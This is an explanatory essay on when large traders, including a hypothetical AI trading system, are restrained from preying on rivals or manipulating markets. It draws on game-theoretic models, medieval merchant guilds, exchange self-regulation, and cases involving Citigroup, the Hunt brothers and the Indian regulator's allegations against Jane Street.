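The pessimists' argument therefore applies mainly to a trader that doesn't need other traders. One that merely trades in large volume or has power over prices may still be exposed. If it borrows heavily, as the Hunt brothers did, or its clients can withdraw their money at short notice, it will sometimes have to close large positions while other traders can see it doing so. Whether an AI trader is exposed in this way depends on how its owners finance it.

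Suppose the bond-trading system has to sell a block in one period out of 100, and the other large dealer in one out of ten. A truce would then cost the system about $79,000 per period on average, so it has no reason to agree to one. If the system were forced to sell as often as the other dealer, the truce would be worth $110,000 per period to it. Deep reserves protect a trader only while they can cover its positions, and a trader that uses its strength to build ever larger positions will eventually need others to hold back.

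In the model, cooperation among dealers protects pension funds less than it protects the dealers. A fund that cannot prey on other traders has no restraint to offer in return for theirs, so it is left out of the arrangement. In Carlin and colleagues' account, when an outsider needs to sell, the dealers can either prey on it or take it on as a client and charge for handling the sale. In the example above, a fund would pay up to $2 million to avoid being preyed on. The dealers can charge for this because their cooperation lets them sell the fund's bonds smoothly. An outside observer would see calm prices and wide margins, and could easily mistake them for signs of good conduct.

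### When the stakes are high

So far every forced sale has been the same size. A truce is harder to keep when sizes vary. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) identified the reason in ordinary industries. Suppose several companies keep prices high by mutual understanding. A company that undercuts the others during a boom wins an unusually large amount of business, but the punishment comes later, when demand will probably be closer to average. G therefore depends on conditions today, while L depends on what the companies expect in a typical future period. Rotemberg and Saloner concluded that such companies have to accept lower profits in a boom, and may have to cut prices, to keep the temptation to undercut small enough for everyone to resist.

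Early support for the theory came from American railroads in the 1880s, carmakers in the 1950s and cement prices. Later evidence is mixed. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames* reports that prices in high-margin industries tend to move against the business cycle more than prices elsewhere, as the theory predicts, but finds little sign of outright price wars in either booms or recessions.

The temptation rises even faster in the trading model. Doubling the size of a block quadruples the predator's profit, because the price moves twice as far and the predator can trade twice as many bonds. Carlin and colleagues describe an arrangement in which traders spare each other up to a certain block size and prey on anything larger. Nobody punishes a trader for preying on a larger block, and the traders go back to sparing each other in the next period.

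Suppose the sizes of forced trades follow a bell curve and each dealer has to trade half the time. The minimum δ for any truce of this kind is then 0.86, up from 0.57 when all blocks were the same size. At that minimum, the truce covers trades of up to about 1.37 standard deviations, or 83% of them. But the other 17% are the largest and account for about 60% of the damage that predation could do, so a trader that usually looks well behaved could still be doing most of the harm it can.

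The truce fails much less often when the dealers are more patient. At a δ of 0.93, they can extend it to trades of up to about three standard deviations, and fewer than one in 500 trades are larger. Markets may have more very large shocks than a bell curve predicts, in which case the truce would fail more often.

Occasional breakdowns in truces between traders would fit the history of the stock market. Carlin and colleagues cite a study that counted only 14 months of unusually poor liquidity between 1962 and 1999. But liquidity can fall for many other reasons, so the count is weak evidence that truces broke down.

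Traders also stop cooperating with one that is close to ruin, when it most needs protection. As Carlin and colleagues note, they expect the relationship to end soon, so cooperation breaks down as it does in any game with a known last round. A trader that expects to outgrow its counterparties may have a similar reason to stop cooperating with them just as they become more vulnerable.

### Contact across several markets

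Large traders usually meet in more than one market, so a trader that cheats in bonds could also lose cooperation in currencies. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) works out when this makes cooperation easier. *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information* (Thomas, 1998) illustrates the argument with two companies that compete on price. In one market, they can cooperate if the discount factor δ is at least 0.5. In the other, the future counts for less, as if they met only every second period, so δ must be at least 0.707. If cheating in either market ends cooperation in both, a δ of 0.618 is enough for both markets, because the deterrent in the first is stronger than needed and the excess makes up for the shortfall in the second.

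Linking two identical markets does not deter cheating any better in this simple setting. The companies can threaten twice the punishment, but a company that decides to cheat will cheat in both markets and gain twice as much.

When the stakes vary, linking markets can help sustain cooperation even if the markets are alike, because an exceptional opportunity in one may coincide with ordinary conditions in the others. If each dealer has to trade half the time, Carlin and colleagues' figures imply that the minimum δ falls from 0.86 in one market to 0.82 in two and 0.72 in ten. Sekiguchi (2015), in *Multimarket contact under demand fluctuations*, found that the harm fluctuations do to cooperation almost disappears as the number of markets grows. That result requires equally matched, sufficiently patient players and markets that fluctuate independently. But financial markets often fall together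 in a crisis, when forced sales are largest.

Linked markets can also fail together. Thomas gives an example in which each of two markets has a one in four chance of a bad result that looks like cheating. If the markets are separate, cooperation breaks down in both one time in 16. If they are linked, so that a bad result in either ends cooperation in both, it breaks down in both seven times in 16. Carlin and colleagues predict the same pattern for traders, in which breakdowns are less frequent but spread further.

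Meeting the same rivals in several markets gives a trader no extra reason to cooperate if it is stronger than them in all of those markets. Eizenberg, Shilian and Blanga (2021), in *Estimating the Potential Effect of Multi-Market Contact on the Intensity of Competition*, found that contact across markets has little effect unless one company is easier to restrain in one market and the other is easier to restrain in another. They tested this on packaged hummus and instant coffee in Israel, where the same two companies lead both markets. This contact could have raised prices only slightly, partly because the two companies did not have matching strengths in different markets.

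The bond-trading system's reserves don't free it from restraint in the bond market if it needs the same dealer in another market. Sparing the dealer in bonds loses the system $79,000 per period. Suppose the two also trade currencies, with the same amounts at stake, and both have to make a forced trade there one time in ten. A truce in currencies is then worth $110,000 per period to the system. If the other dealer insists on a truce in both markets or neither, the system comes out $31,000 per period ahead by accepting, and with enough patience it will spare the dealer in bonds as well. If the system were as secure in currencies as it is in bonds, a truce in both markets would instead double its loss.

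## The case that only collective enforcement restrains the powerful

A single pension fund's business is worth too little to deter the bond-trading system from a $5 million manipulation, but the business of all 200 funds is worth $190 million to it. If cheating one fund meant losing all 200, the system would have good reason to deal honestly with each. People who hold the third position accept that a dominant trader can ignore customers who act separately, but think many small parties can discipline a large one if something makes them act together. Their best-known evidence comes from medieval merchants, who traded in foreign cities whose rulers could easily rob them.

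### Why a ruler could afford to rob one merchant

In 1994 Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast published a model of this problem. Greif later restated the model in a book chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*. In the model, a ruler earns tolls from foreign merchants and pays for their protection. He can save money by leaving some of them unprotected, or he can take their goods. A merchant treated this way can stay away, and the ruler then loses that merchant's tolls.

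This threat works while there are few merchants. As more arrive, each adds less to the city's total trade. In the model, trade reaches its efficient volume when one more merchant would add nothing, and at that point the ruler loses almost nothing by losing a merchant.

Suppose a city's trade is worth 200x − x² florins a season when x merchants visit. Trade peaks at 10,000 florins with 100 merchants, who bring goods worth 100 florins each. After paying for protection, the ruler keeps 6% of the value of trade, and his δ is 0.95. The ruler can still seize a merchant's goods after the merchant has paid the toll.

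If the ruler robs one of the 100 merchants and only that merchant stops coming, the ruler gains 100 florins. Trade falls from 10,000 florins to 9,999, which costs him 0.06 florins a season, worth 1.14 florins today. If only ten merchants came, each would bring goods worth 190 florins, but robbing one would cost the ruler future tolls worth 206 florins, so he would leave that merchant alone. With these numbers, if each merchant threatens to stay away only when he himself is robbed, the threats protect at most 22 merchants, and trade reaches only 39% of its potential value.

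In the model each merchant is a vanishingly small part of the total, so L is zero at the efficient volume, and no amount of patience makes up for that. The bond-trading system may be in a similar position, because if it has limited money to put into bonds, it could replace most of a departing fund's business with trades from the other funds.

### Why an uncoordinated boycott fails

If a robbed merchant warns his friends and four of them leave with him, the ruler loses tolls worth 28.50 florins today, much less than the 100 he stole. Nine friends would have to leave with the victim to make the robbery unprofitable, or 29 if the same trade were split among 1,000 smaller merchants. Greif and his co-authors proved that when merchants are small enough, no fixed number of friends per victim can protect trade at its efficient volume.

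Rulers could also mistreat one group of merchants and spare the others. Around 1050 the ruler of Sicily doubled the tariff for Jewish traders only, and two attacks on the Genoese quarter of Constantinople left the other Italian merchants unharmed. Merchants who had lost nothing had little reason to leave, and because news was slow and agreements were vague, they often could not tell who had broken a promise.

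If all 100 merchants leave, the ruler loses 600 florins a season, worth 11,400 florins today, which is more than all the goods in the city. A guild could therefore protect everyone just by announcing an embargo, as long as the merchants obey it. Even if the guild noticed the robbery of a single merchant only one time in 100, the ruler's expected loss would be 114 florins, more than the 100 he gained. The inequality is the same as before, but L is now the whole group's trade, which can make up for a very low q.

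The embargo is weak because merchants are tempted to break it. Once most have left, each remaining merchant is valuable to the ruler again, so he can credibly promise to treat that merchant well. In the example, 22 merchants could trade safely during the embargo. The ruler could then rob the other 78 of 7,800 florins and lose only about 6,900 florins in future tolls.

A guild can keep its members from breaking a trade embargo if it can punish them. Many guilds controlled retail trade in their home towns, so an expelled merchant lost a good source of income. Under Flemish regulations of 1240, a merchant who ignored a ban lost the right to sell, lodge or eat with the others. When a Genoese merchant passed through the Persian city of Tabriz during an embargo in 1343, his father had to explain the visit to Genoa's board of overseas trade. The board acquitted the son because he had fallen ill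 and carried no merchandise.

According to Greif, this also explains why powerful rulers encouraged foreign merchants to organise. When merchants had no other reason to believe a ruler's promises, he gained trade by giving them the means to punish him if he broke them.

### Embargoes that held and embargoes that leaked

The history of Bruges is the most useful evidence, because the same merchants boycotted the same city before and after they learned to discipline each other. In 1280 the German merchants and most other foreigners moved their trade to nearby Aardenburg. Bruges signed a new agreement two years later, then kept its word to the others but not to the Germans. Greif attributes this to the fact that the Germans' local office had authority only over merchants who were in Bruges at the time.

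In 1284 the German towns embargoed Norway after Norwegians plundered a German ship. They posted ships in the Danish straits to stop smuggling, and when Bremen refused to take part, they expelled its merchants from every German trading office abroad. Norway ran short of food and gave way. The Germans boycotted Bruges again from 1307 to 1309, this time alone, and Bruges then respected their rights for decades. Much else could have changed in the 27 years between the two Bruges boycotts, but the sequence fits the theory well.

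Other embargoes had mixed results. The Sicilian ruler dropped his extra tariff after the traders sent their goods to Tunisia for a year. Genoa embargoed Tabriz in 1340 after the ruler of Tabriz confiscated Genoese goods, and in 1344 he promised compensation and better treatment. When the merchants returned, they lost goods worth 200,000 lire, and many lost their lives.

Dessí and Ogilvie, in *Social Capital and Collusion*, argue that guild boycotts usually leaked too much to discipline anyone. Most large trading centres had half a dozen or more rival foreign guilds. When Pisa's merchants embargoed Sicily in 1137, the Genoese and Venetians went on trading there. The two accounts disagree most directly about the German embargo of Bruges in 1358. Greif counts it as a success because Cologne turned down the privileges Bruges offered it to break the embargo, and Bruges came to terms in 1360. Dessí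 and Ogilvie point to the smuggling, and to the rewards that Flemish rulers later gave Kampen and Nuremberg, the main embargo-breakers. But they accept that Flanders suffered. A partial embargo can still deter. In the florin example, an embargo that 22 merchants break still makes it unprofitable to rob one merchant, or even 60.

Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011) also criticized the theory, though they accepted much of it. In *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, they showed that the need for a guild depends on what the ruler gains by cheating. Threats by individual merchants can work as well as a guild's if he saves only the extra cost of protecting the merchants he neglects, but not if he seizes goods, as in the example. They also noted that merchants usually called an embargo only after a city had refused to pay compensation. When they added a demand for compensation to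 the model, merchants had reason to keep the embargo without any threat from the guild, which needed only to spread information and control its membership.

### A record-keeper for strangers

Merchants also had to trust each other, often without expecting to meet again. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) argued that reputation could work among such strangers through a judge, or "law merchant", who had no power to seize anything but kept a list of traders who owed damages.

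Before a deal, each trader pays the judge to check the other's record. If one cheats, the other can complain, at a further cost, and the judge awards damages. If the cheat refuses to pay, the judge records the debt and nobody will deal honestly with that trader again. Only traders who paid for a check can complain, so each buys information for their own protection and also helps to punish past cheats.

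In one of the paper's examples, honest trade earns each side 1, and cheating an honest partner earns 7. Checking a record costs 1/3, and making a complaint costs 3. The system still keeps traders honest if δ is at least 0.9. In the inequality, G is 6, L is 2/3 (the honest profit left after the fee for checking), and the judge has raised q from 0 to 1.

The judge could abuse this position by threatening to falsify honest traders' records. Milgrom and colleagues found that traders can resist if each expects that paying one bribe will only bring further demands. In the same example, preventing this extortion raises the minimum δ only slightly, to about 0.91. They thought a harder problem was the trader who has cheated and offers the judge part of the proceeds to hide it.

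The model's judge is based on the Champagne fairs, the centre of European trade around 1200, but historians doubt that the fairs worked as the model describes. Edwards and Ogilvie found in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (2011) that the counts of Champagne ran public courts there, and that by the 1260s their fair-wardens could confiscate goods and fine or imprison people. Kadens, in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, rejects the wider story of a private merchants' law as a myth. The logic of the model does not depend on the history, but the fairs are poor evidence that record-keeping can work without the threat of force.

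The counts did use collective exclusion. After Piacenzans robbed merchants travelling to the fairs in 1242–3, the count threatened to ban all merchants from Piacenza unless the victims received compensation.

### Modern versions of the guild

Financial markets have several institutions that work like a guild or a law merchant, and each changes a different part of the inequality.

Pirrong's *Exchanges* describes how the Chicago Board of Trade suspended firms that broke their contracts and prohibited the remaining members from trading with them, much as a guild forbade trade with an embargoed city. Expelling a trader from an exchange raises L from one customer's business to everything the trader earns there, less whatever it could recover elsewhere, so expulsion is a weak threat to a trader that can make most of its profit on other venues.

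A licence raises L further, because a regulator can withdraw it and shut the trader out of those other venues too. In the bond example, this raises the largest gain that guaranteed punishment can deter from $38 million back to $190 million. Exchanges and regulators can also raise q by keeping disciplinary records that are available to each new counterparty.

Margin is money that a trader deposits as security for its contracts. The Chicago Board of Trade had margin rules by 1867, and the Minneapolis grain exchange developed the first modern clearing house, in which members share the risk that one of them fails to pay, in 1891. Margin lowers G for a trader tempted to break a promise. If the system owes $30 million on a losing contract and has deposited $25 million, it saves only $5 million by walking away. Margin does much less against manipulation, because a manipulator usually wants its contracts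 honoured.

Position limits cap how much of a contract one trader may hold. The profit from a false closing price grows with the trader's holding, so a limit lowers G for manipulation, and a tight one can remove most of the temptation even if nobody can tell whether the trader has cheated. Position limits are therefore especially useful where q is low, but only if they cover all the trader's holdings whose value depends on the price.

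### When expulsion is too weak or too expensive

The Chicago grain trade of the 1860s shows how little expulsion can matter to a powerful trader. Warehouse operators stored the grain that other members of the Board of Trade bought and sold. They mixed poor grain with good so that the blend just met the standard for its grade, and they traded on what they alone knew about the stocks. Everyone knew who was responsible, and the Board tried to impose better grading and disclosure. But its only penalty was expulsion, and according to Pirrong the warehousemen earned more from these practices than from their membership.

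The Board turned to the Illinois legislature, which regulated the warehouses. The operators sued, and the resulting decision in *Munn v. Illinois* gave American states broad powers to regulate private business. The episode partly supports the third position, since collective enforcement did arrive, but it came from the state because the traders' own association could not provide it.

An exchange may also find expulsion too expensive. Suppose it collects $30 million a year in fees, a third of them from the bond-trading system. Expelling the system would cost it $10 million a year unless other traders filled the gap. If the exchange cared only about fees, it would expel the system only if keeping it would drive away traders who pay more than half of the other $20 million.

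The cryptocurrency exchange Binance may have had to choose between enforcing its rules against a top client and keeping that client's business. In 2024 former insiders told the Wall Street Journal that Binance's investigators had found the trading firm DWF Labs, a top client, manipulating markets, as reprinted in Financial News' *Binance pledged to thwart suspicious trading*. The surveillance team recommended removing DWF, according to bitbank's *Binance、DWFが相場操縦をしていると分析*, a Japanese summary of the report. The summary adds that VIP clients accounted for two thirds of Binance's trading volume. The head of the VIP department challenged the findings, DL News reported, and a second inquiry concluded that there was too little evidence of market abuse. Binance dismissed the head of the investigation a week after he reported his findings. It believed he had worked too closely with a competitor of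 DWF that had complained about the firm.

That explanation may be true, and the investigators had removed another client, the Tron Foundation, the summer before. But the people who judged the evidence worked for a company that stood to lose the client's fees. This is close to the bribery problem that Milgrom and colleagues found hardest. A later case suggests the difficulty went beyond one client. Citing unnamed sources and internal documents, Fortune (2026) reported that Binance fired at least five investigators after its compliance team found more than $1 billion reaching entities tied to Iran, even though the company had agreed to government-imposed monitors.

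Older, member-owned exchanges did little better against manipulation. Pirrong (1995), in *The Self-Regulation of Commodity Exchanges*, examined ten exchanges in the years before laws prohibited manipulation and found that they took few or no measures against it. Members had little reason to consider the harm to outsiders. They also feared that an exchange with the power to rewrite contracts during a crisis would use it to help influential traders. A law review article, *A Merry-Go-Round of Metal and Manipulation*, argues that the conflict of interest has grown since exchanges became shareholder-owned companies.

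Defenders of collective enforcement can reply that an exchange has less expensive penalties than expulsion. It can lower a trader's position limit or demand a larger deposit and still keep most of its fees. It can also exclude the trader only until the trader compensates its victims, as medieval merchants seem to have done with embargoes. These measures make it cheaper to punish a large client, but an exchange that depends on the client may still prefer not to find it guilty.

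### When the powerful help to write the rules

In the guild model the powerful party is a ruler outside the guild, but a dominant trader on an exchange is usually a member of it, and may vote on its rules or sit on its committees. Ogilvie (2014), in *The Economics of Guilds*, argues that guilds let merchants and political elites enrich themselves together at the expense of everyone else. Dessí and Ogilvie document that guilds gave rulers money, cheap loans and military help in return for monopolies. Greif accepts that organisations could come to benefit their members at others' expense. After the Hansa, the league of German trading towns, had secured its members' rights, it used its power to crush competing merchants.

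A similar dispute arose in the United States in 2020, when the Commodity Futures Trading Commission left some enforcement of its new position limits to the exchanges. The commission's majority thought exchanges were best placed to prevent manipulation. Commissioner Dan Berkovitz objected that under the rule "the players on the field are the referees", according to IATP, an advocacy group that opposed the rule. IATP added that exchanges face no penalty from the commission if they fail to enforce the limits.

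One reply is that some rule-makers have a reason to protect the whole market. Edwards and Ogilvie attribute the rise of the Champagne fairs partly to the counts' refusal to sell privileges that would have restricted trade. The counts earned a great deal from the fairs and would have lost money if merchants stayed away. A dominant trader could also want rules that bind it, because customers who can punish it may bring it more business. Rulers welcomed guilds for the same reason. But this applies only if the trader needs its customers' trust, and one that profits mainly from moving prices on an anonymous exchange has more to gain from weak rules.

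A regulator that does not depend on trading fees can exclude a firm that an exchange would want to keep. In July 2025 India's securities regulator, Sebi, barred the American trading firm Jane Street from the country's securities market over alleged manipulation. The firm denies the allegations, which concern its influence on an index of bank shares (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). It told an appeals tribunal that surveillance reports by the National Stock Exchange had found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026). Sebi replied in October 2026 that the firm already had enough material to answer the case and should explain its trades instead of asking for more documents (Business Standard, *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells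 SAT in hearing*, 2026). Fifteen months after the ban, one of the strongest penalties available to Sebi, the two sides were still disputing whether the firm had manipulated the market.

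## Whether a large trader can profit from destabilising its own market

It is not obvious that a dominant trader can gain by manipulating its market, though optimists, pessimists and supporters of collective enforcement all assume that it has something to gain by cheating. Pushing a price costs money, and a trader large enough to disrupt a market usually has a lot of its own money at risk there. If manipulation were seldom profitable, the gain from cheating, G, would be small, and even weak threats would restrain the trader.

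### Why pushing a price usually loses money

In the example of the two dealers, trading one million bonds moved the price by $6. If the bond-trading system buys a million bonds, the price rises from $100 to $106 and the system pays an average of $103 per bond. When it sells them, the price falls back to $100 and the system receives an average of $103. It has moved the price by 6% but earned nothing, and fees and the extra cost of trading turn this into a loss. Buying two million bonds would not help, because the price would rise further and then fall back along the same path.

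Brunnermeier and Pedersen built their model so that a trader can profit from the effect of other people's trades on the price, but not from the effect of its own. Real markets don't follow this rule exactly, but a manipulator in them also needs somebody else to trade at the wrong price.

Some traders follow trends, either because they take a rising price as a sign of good news or because they have programmed their computers to buy whatever is going up. If their buying pushes the price up from $106 to $108, the system can sell its million bonds at an average of $105 and make $2 million. But trend followers who keep losing money this way may stop.

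A manipulator can also profit in a different market, because many contracts pay out according to the price of something else at a set time. Suppose pushing the closing price of the bonds up by $1 costs the system $1 million, and the cost rises with the square of the push, so that $2 costs $4 million. Suppose the system also holds contracts that gain $5 million for every $1 rise in the closing price. The most profitable push is then $2.50, which costs $6.25 million and earns $12.5 million on the contracts. With twice as many contracts, the most profitable push is $5, which costs $25 million and earns $50 million.

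Doubling the number of contracts quadruples the profit, G, from $6.25 million to $25 million. Larger trading volume tends to raise both sides of the inequality, but here G grows with the square of the system's position, while the business it could lose probably grows only in proportion to its size. This growth in G stops when the system's orders start to move the price of the contracts themselves, or when the system reaches a position limit.

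### Driving a rival into a forced sale

A predator profits from a victim who is forced to sell. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's numerical example, two large traders each hold 8 shares, the price is 116, and every share sold lowers it by 1. One gets into difficulty and has to sell everything. As in the example of the two dealers, the other trader, the predator, sells at the same time, so both get an average of 108 per share and the price falls to 100. The predator then buys its 8 shares back at an average of 104, for a total gain of 32.

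The predator can gain more if it causes the rival's difficulty itself. Suppose the rival is solvent but has borrowed heavily, and its lender will make it sell if the price falls below 110. The predator sells first, at an average of 112, and takes the price down to 108. The lender then forces the sale, the price drops to 100, and the predator buys back at an average of 104, for a gain of 64. If the lender had not forced a sale until the price fell to 105, the predator would have had to buy its shares back for as much as it sold them for.

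After a successful attack, the predator is no richer on paper, because the shares it has bought back are worth 108 each instead of 116. It profits only if it can hold them until the price recovers, as the model predicts it will. A predator whose lenders are nervous might have to sell before then. Large reserves therefore raise G as well as lowering L.

One trader's failure can also cause others. Brunnermeier and Pedersen show that the more traders everyone expects to fail, the more money each trader needs to survive, because more forced selling will follow. They describe a market in which one trader's loss elsewhere brings down three others that would otherwise have been safe. Two healthy traders selling together may also bring down a rival that neither could have brought down alone.

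Competition between predators protects their victims, because each predator stops selling sooner in order to buy the cheap shares before the others do. In one set of the paper's examples, the price falls 3.3 below its eventual level when two predators prey on one victim, but only 0.3 below it when 18 predators prey on nine victims with the same total holdings. A trader in difficulty is therefore most at risk when it has one dominant rival.

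The evidence from real markets is mostly anecdotal. When the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was close to collapse in 1998, Business Week reported that Goldman Sachs and other firms that dealt with it had sold the same assets it needed to sell. Lenders are especially well placed to do this, because they know what a borrower owns and can decide when it has to sell. Brokers gave Granite Partners, a fund with assets that were hard to sell, less than 24 hours to find more cash. Two of them then allegedly sold some of those assets below market prices at an auction closed to most investors.

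### Citigroup's bond trades in August 2004

On 2 August 2004, Citigroup sold €11.3 billion of European government bonds in 18 seconds on the electronic market EuroMTS, then bought back €3.8 billion an hour later, according to GlobalCapital's *FSA sends confusing signal with £14m Citigroup fine*. It sold another €1.5 billion on other markets.

A sale this large would normally push the price down long before the seller had finished. But dealers on EuroMTS had to keep quoting prices, with only a small gap between their buying and selling prices. According to Central Banking's *News in debt*, the trades exploited this obligation. Citigroup could accept the dealers' standing offers to buy almost all at once, before the dealers had time to lower their prices.

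Central Banking estimated Citigroup's profit at €17 million. The FSA (2005), the UK's financial regulator at the time, made Citigroup give up £9,960,860 in profit (about €15 million) and pay a further £4 million. With no other consequences, having to give up the profit and pay a penalty of two fifths of it makes such trades lose money on average only if regulators catch at least five in every seven.

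The FSA fined Citigroup for carelessness and poor control of its business, and found that the trades had temporarily disrupted the market (Mondo Visione, *UK's Financial Services Authority Fines Citigroup £13.9 Million (€20.9mn) For Eurobond Trades*, 2005). Varma thought even this was unjustified, and credited the trades with exposing serious flaws in the market (*FSA order on Citigroup misguided*, 2005).

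The governments that had issued the bonds did more damage to Citigroup than the regulator did. In 2003, Citigroup arranged 10.1% of their debt sales, the largest share of any bank. In the almost two years after the trades, it arranged only 2.3% of the €155 billion they sold, according to Bloomberg figures in the NZ Herald. *Citigroup still affected by 'Dr Evil' bond strategy* (Dr Evil was the code name for the trades) reports that the bank also fell from third to 14th among advisers on European privatisations.

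If Citigroup had kept its 2003 share, it would have arranged about €12 billion more government debt. At an assumed fee of 0.15%, that would have earned it €18 million, roughly what it made from the trades. It also lost privatisation work. Some of the decline may have had other causes, and the boycott was not complete. Euromoney's *Strong medicine from Dr Evil* reports that Greece broke the boycott on a €5 billion bond, and that some rival bankers suspected Citigroup of still taking part in other sales indirectly. But Citigroup's senior bankers clearly took the threat seriously. GlobalCapital's *Under pressure, Citigroup climbs down on govie raid* reports that they spent much of that August travelling between European capitals to reassure governments.

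The dealers on the other side of the trades were divided. One head of trading, quoted in GlobalCapital's *Citigroup under scrutiny as memo hints at trade intent*, would have considered the sale fair if Citigroup was filling genuine orders, but wanted the bank banned if it had pushed prices up in order to drive them down again. EuroMTS did not expel Citigroup over the sale, though its parent company's appeals board ruled in October 2005 that the bank had broken the market's rules of conduct (Mondo Visione's *MTS Wise Men Committee* (2005)).

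The dealers bore the losses, but the governments could punish Citigroup because they controlled work it wanted. A trading system with no such work to lose would have had much less reason to hold back.

### Cornering the supply

Sellers in a futures market often promise to deliver something they do not yet own. In a corner, one trader buys many of these promises and much of the available supply, so the sellers have to deal with that trader.

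Suppose sellers have promised to deliver 100 tonnes of a metal to one trader at $1,000 a tonne. Only 120 tonnes are in store, and the trader already owns 50 of them, bought at the same price. The sellers can find at most 70 tonnes elsewhere, so they have to pay the trader to release them from the other 30. If the trader sets the price at $3,000 a tonne, it makes $2,000 on each of those 30 tonnes, or $60,000. But it now owns all 120 tonnes and has to sell them to people who no longer need them. If it gets an average of $700 a tonne, it loses $36,000 on the metal and makes $24,000 overall.

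That profit depends on buying cheaply. If the trader's own buying had raised its average cost to $1,300 for both the metal and the contracts, it would make $51,000 from the trapped sellers but lose $72,000 on the metal.

The Hunt brothers bought an enormous amount of silver over months of rising prices, but could not sell it at anything near $50 an ounce. In January 1980 the COMEX exchange in New York allowed traders only to close existing positions, which shut out new buyers. By late March silver was below $11. The brothers denied trying to corner the market, but in 1988 a civil jury found that they had conspired to manipulate it, and they filed for bankruptcy soon afterwards.

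Cornelius Vanderbilt did much better from two corners in Harlem Railroad shares in 1863 and 1864. He wanted to control the railroad, so he did not need to sell the shares afterwards.

Allen, Litov and Mei (2006), in *Large Investors, Price Manipulation, and Limits to Arbitrage*, studied well-known corners in stocks and commodities between 1863 and 1980. They found strong evidence that large investors could manipulate prices, and that corners made markets more volatile and hurt the prices of other assets. They also found that a large investor's presence made it risky to bet against an inflated price. Traders who expect the price to fall might bring it down by selling, but they will hesitate if the manipulator can ruin them first. Because the study covers famous corners, it cannot show how often attempts fail.

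### The allegations against Jane Street in India

The case against Jane Street offers an unusually detailed account of how a trader might push prices in one market to profit in another. The allegations come from an interim order that the Indian regulator, Sebi, issued on 3 July 2025 without first hearing the firm. The National Stock Exchange of India reproduces the order in *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025). Jane Street denies manipulation, and the case is unresolved.

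Most of the alleged manipulation concerned BANKNIFTY, an index of 12 Indian bank shares. Options on the index expired every week. A put option pays out if the index closes below an agreed level, and a call option if it closes above one. Shortly before expiry, options give a trader a very large exposure for very little money, which attracts many small traders. On 17 January 2024, more than 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, while only 4,675 traded the shares of all three of the largest banks in the index. Measured by exposure, turnover in the options was 353 times turnover in the shares.

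Sebi alleges that Jane Street pushed prices in the small market and placed its bets in the large one. Sebi's main example is that same day, 17 January, when bank shares opened sharply lower after disappointing results from HDFC Bank. Jane Street bought bank shares and futures in the morning, accounting for 15% to 25% of all trading in most of them. In the first eight minutes the index rose by about 600 points, to 47,177. Meanwhile the firm bet that the index would fall, by buying puts and selling calls. In the afternoon it sold all the shares and futures it had bought, and more, and the index closed at 46,064.

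The table gives the amounts in crore. One crore is 10 million rupees, or about $120,000 at the time.

| | Shares and futures | Index options |
|---|---|---|
| 9:15 to 11:46 | Bought ₹4,370 crore | Increased its bet on a fall by ₹32,115 crore |
| 11:49 to 15:30 | Sold ₹5,372 crore | Closed some positions and let others expire |
| Result for the day | Lost ₹61.6 crore | Gained ₹734.9 crore |

The bet was more than seven times as large as the morning's purchases, so a fall of less than 0.2% in the index, or about 90 points, was enough to cover the loss on the shares and futures. The index fell by more than 1,100 points from its level at 9:22.

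A single option shows where the gain came from. A put with a strike of 47,000 cost about ₹122 at 9:22 and was worth about ₹936 at the close, a gain of ₹814. If the index had stayed at its opening level of 46,574, the put would have been worth at least ₹426 at 9:22. So roughly ₹300 of the gain came from buying while the index was above its opening level, and the other ₹510 came from its later fall below that level. A trader who had expected bank shares to keep falling could also have made that ₹510.

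It is hard to tell how much of either movement Jane Street caused. Sebi compared the price of each trade with the price of the trade before it and added up the differences. By this measure, the firm pushed the index up by 49,048 points in the morning and everyone else pushed it down by 49,194. The index was only at about 47,000, so these figures cannot be the real effects on its level. A buyer who keeps accepting sellers' asking prices adds a small rise to the total each time, even if the price slips back in between. The measure shows that Jane Street traded aggressively, but not where the index would have been without it.

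The reversal is stronger evidence. Buying thousands of crore of shares and futures in the morning and selling them at a loss the same afternoon makes little sense on its own. Jane Street told Sebi in August 2024 that the trades were meant to manage its "delta", or overall exposure to movements in the index. Hedging of this kind is common, and a firm that hedges often loses in one market while gaining in another. But a full hedge would have been about as large as the bet on the options, and the morning's purchases covered less than a seventh of that bet.

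The order describes the same pattern on 15 days in total. Over those days, Jane Street lost ₹199.7 crore in bank shares and futures and gained ₹3,914 crore on the options. On three other days it allegedly marked the close. On 10 July 2024, for example, it sold about ₹2,800 crore of shares and futures in the last hour of trading, while holding options that amounted to a ₹44,154 crore bet on a fall. The options' payout depended on average prices over the last 30 minutes. Sebi puts the gains on those three days at ₹560 crore.

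Sebi found most of these days by starting from the 30 on which Jane Street made the most money on BANKNIFTY options. It stresses that profit is not evidence of wrongdoing and that it relied on the trading patterns. Even so, a sample chosen this way will make the strategy look more reliable than it was, because it would leave out any days on which the firm traded in the same way and lost money on its options.

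The final three days were in May 2025 and involved a broader index, NIFTY. In February the National Stock Exchange, on Sebi's instructions, had warned the firm to stop trading in ways that appeared manipulative, and the firm had promised to follow the rules. If the allegation about May is true, the warning restrained the firm for about three months at most.

For all 21 days, Sebi calculated unlawful gains of ₹4,843 crore, or about $570 million, without deducting the losses on shares and futures. It barred Jane Street from the market until the firm deposited that amount in escrow, to be held during the investigation. After the firm deposited the money, Sebi lifted the ban and told the exchanges to keep watching the firm's trading. The ban secured the money in case Sebi wins, but it did not take away the firm's future business in India.

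Jane Street says that an earlier Sebi review and the exchange's review both found no evidence of manipulation, Kochuveedan reported. The firm wants records from Sebi, including order logs that identify the other parties to its trades. Sebi argues that their names are irrelevant because it has not accused the firm of colluding with them. The tribunal reserved its order on the request on 21 October 2026, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026). Sebi said the case was still at the investigative stage.

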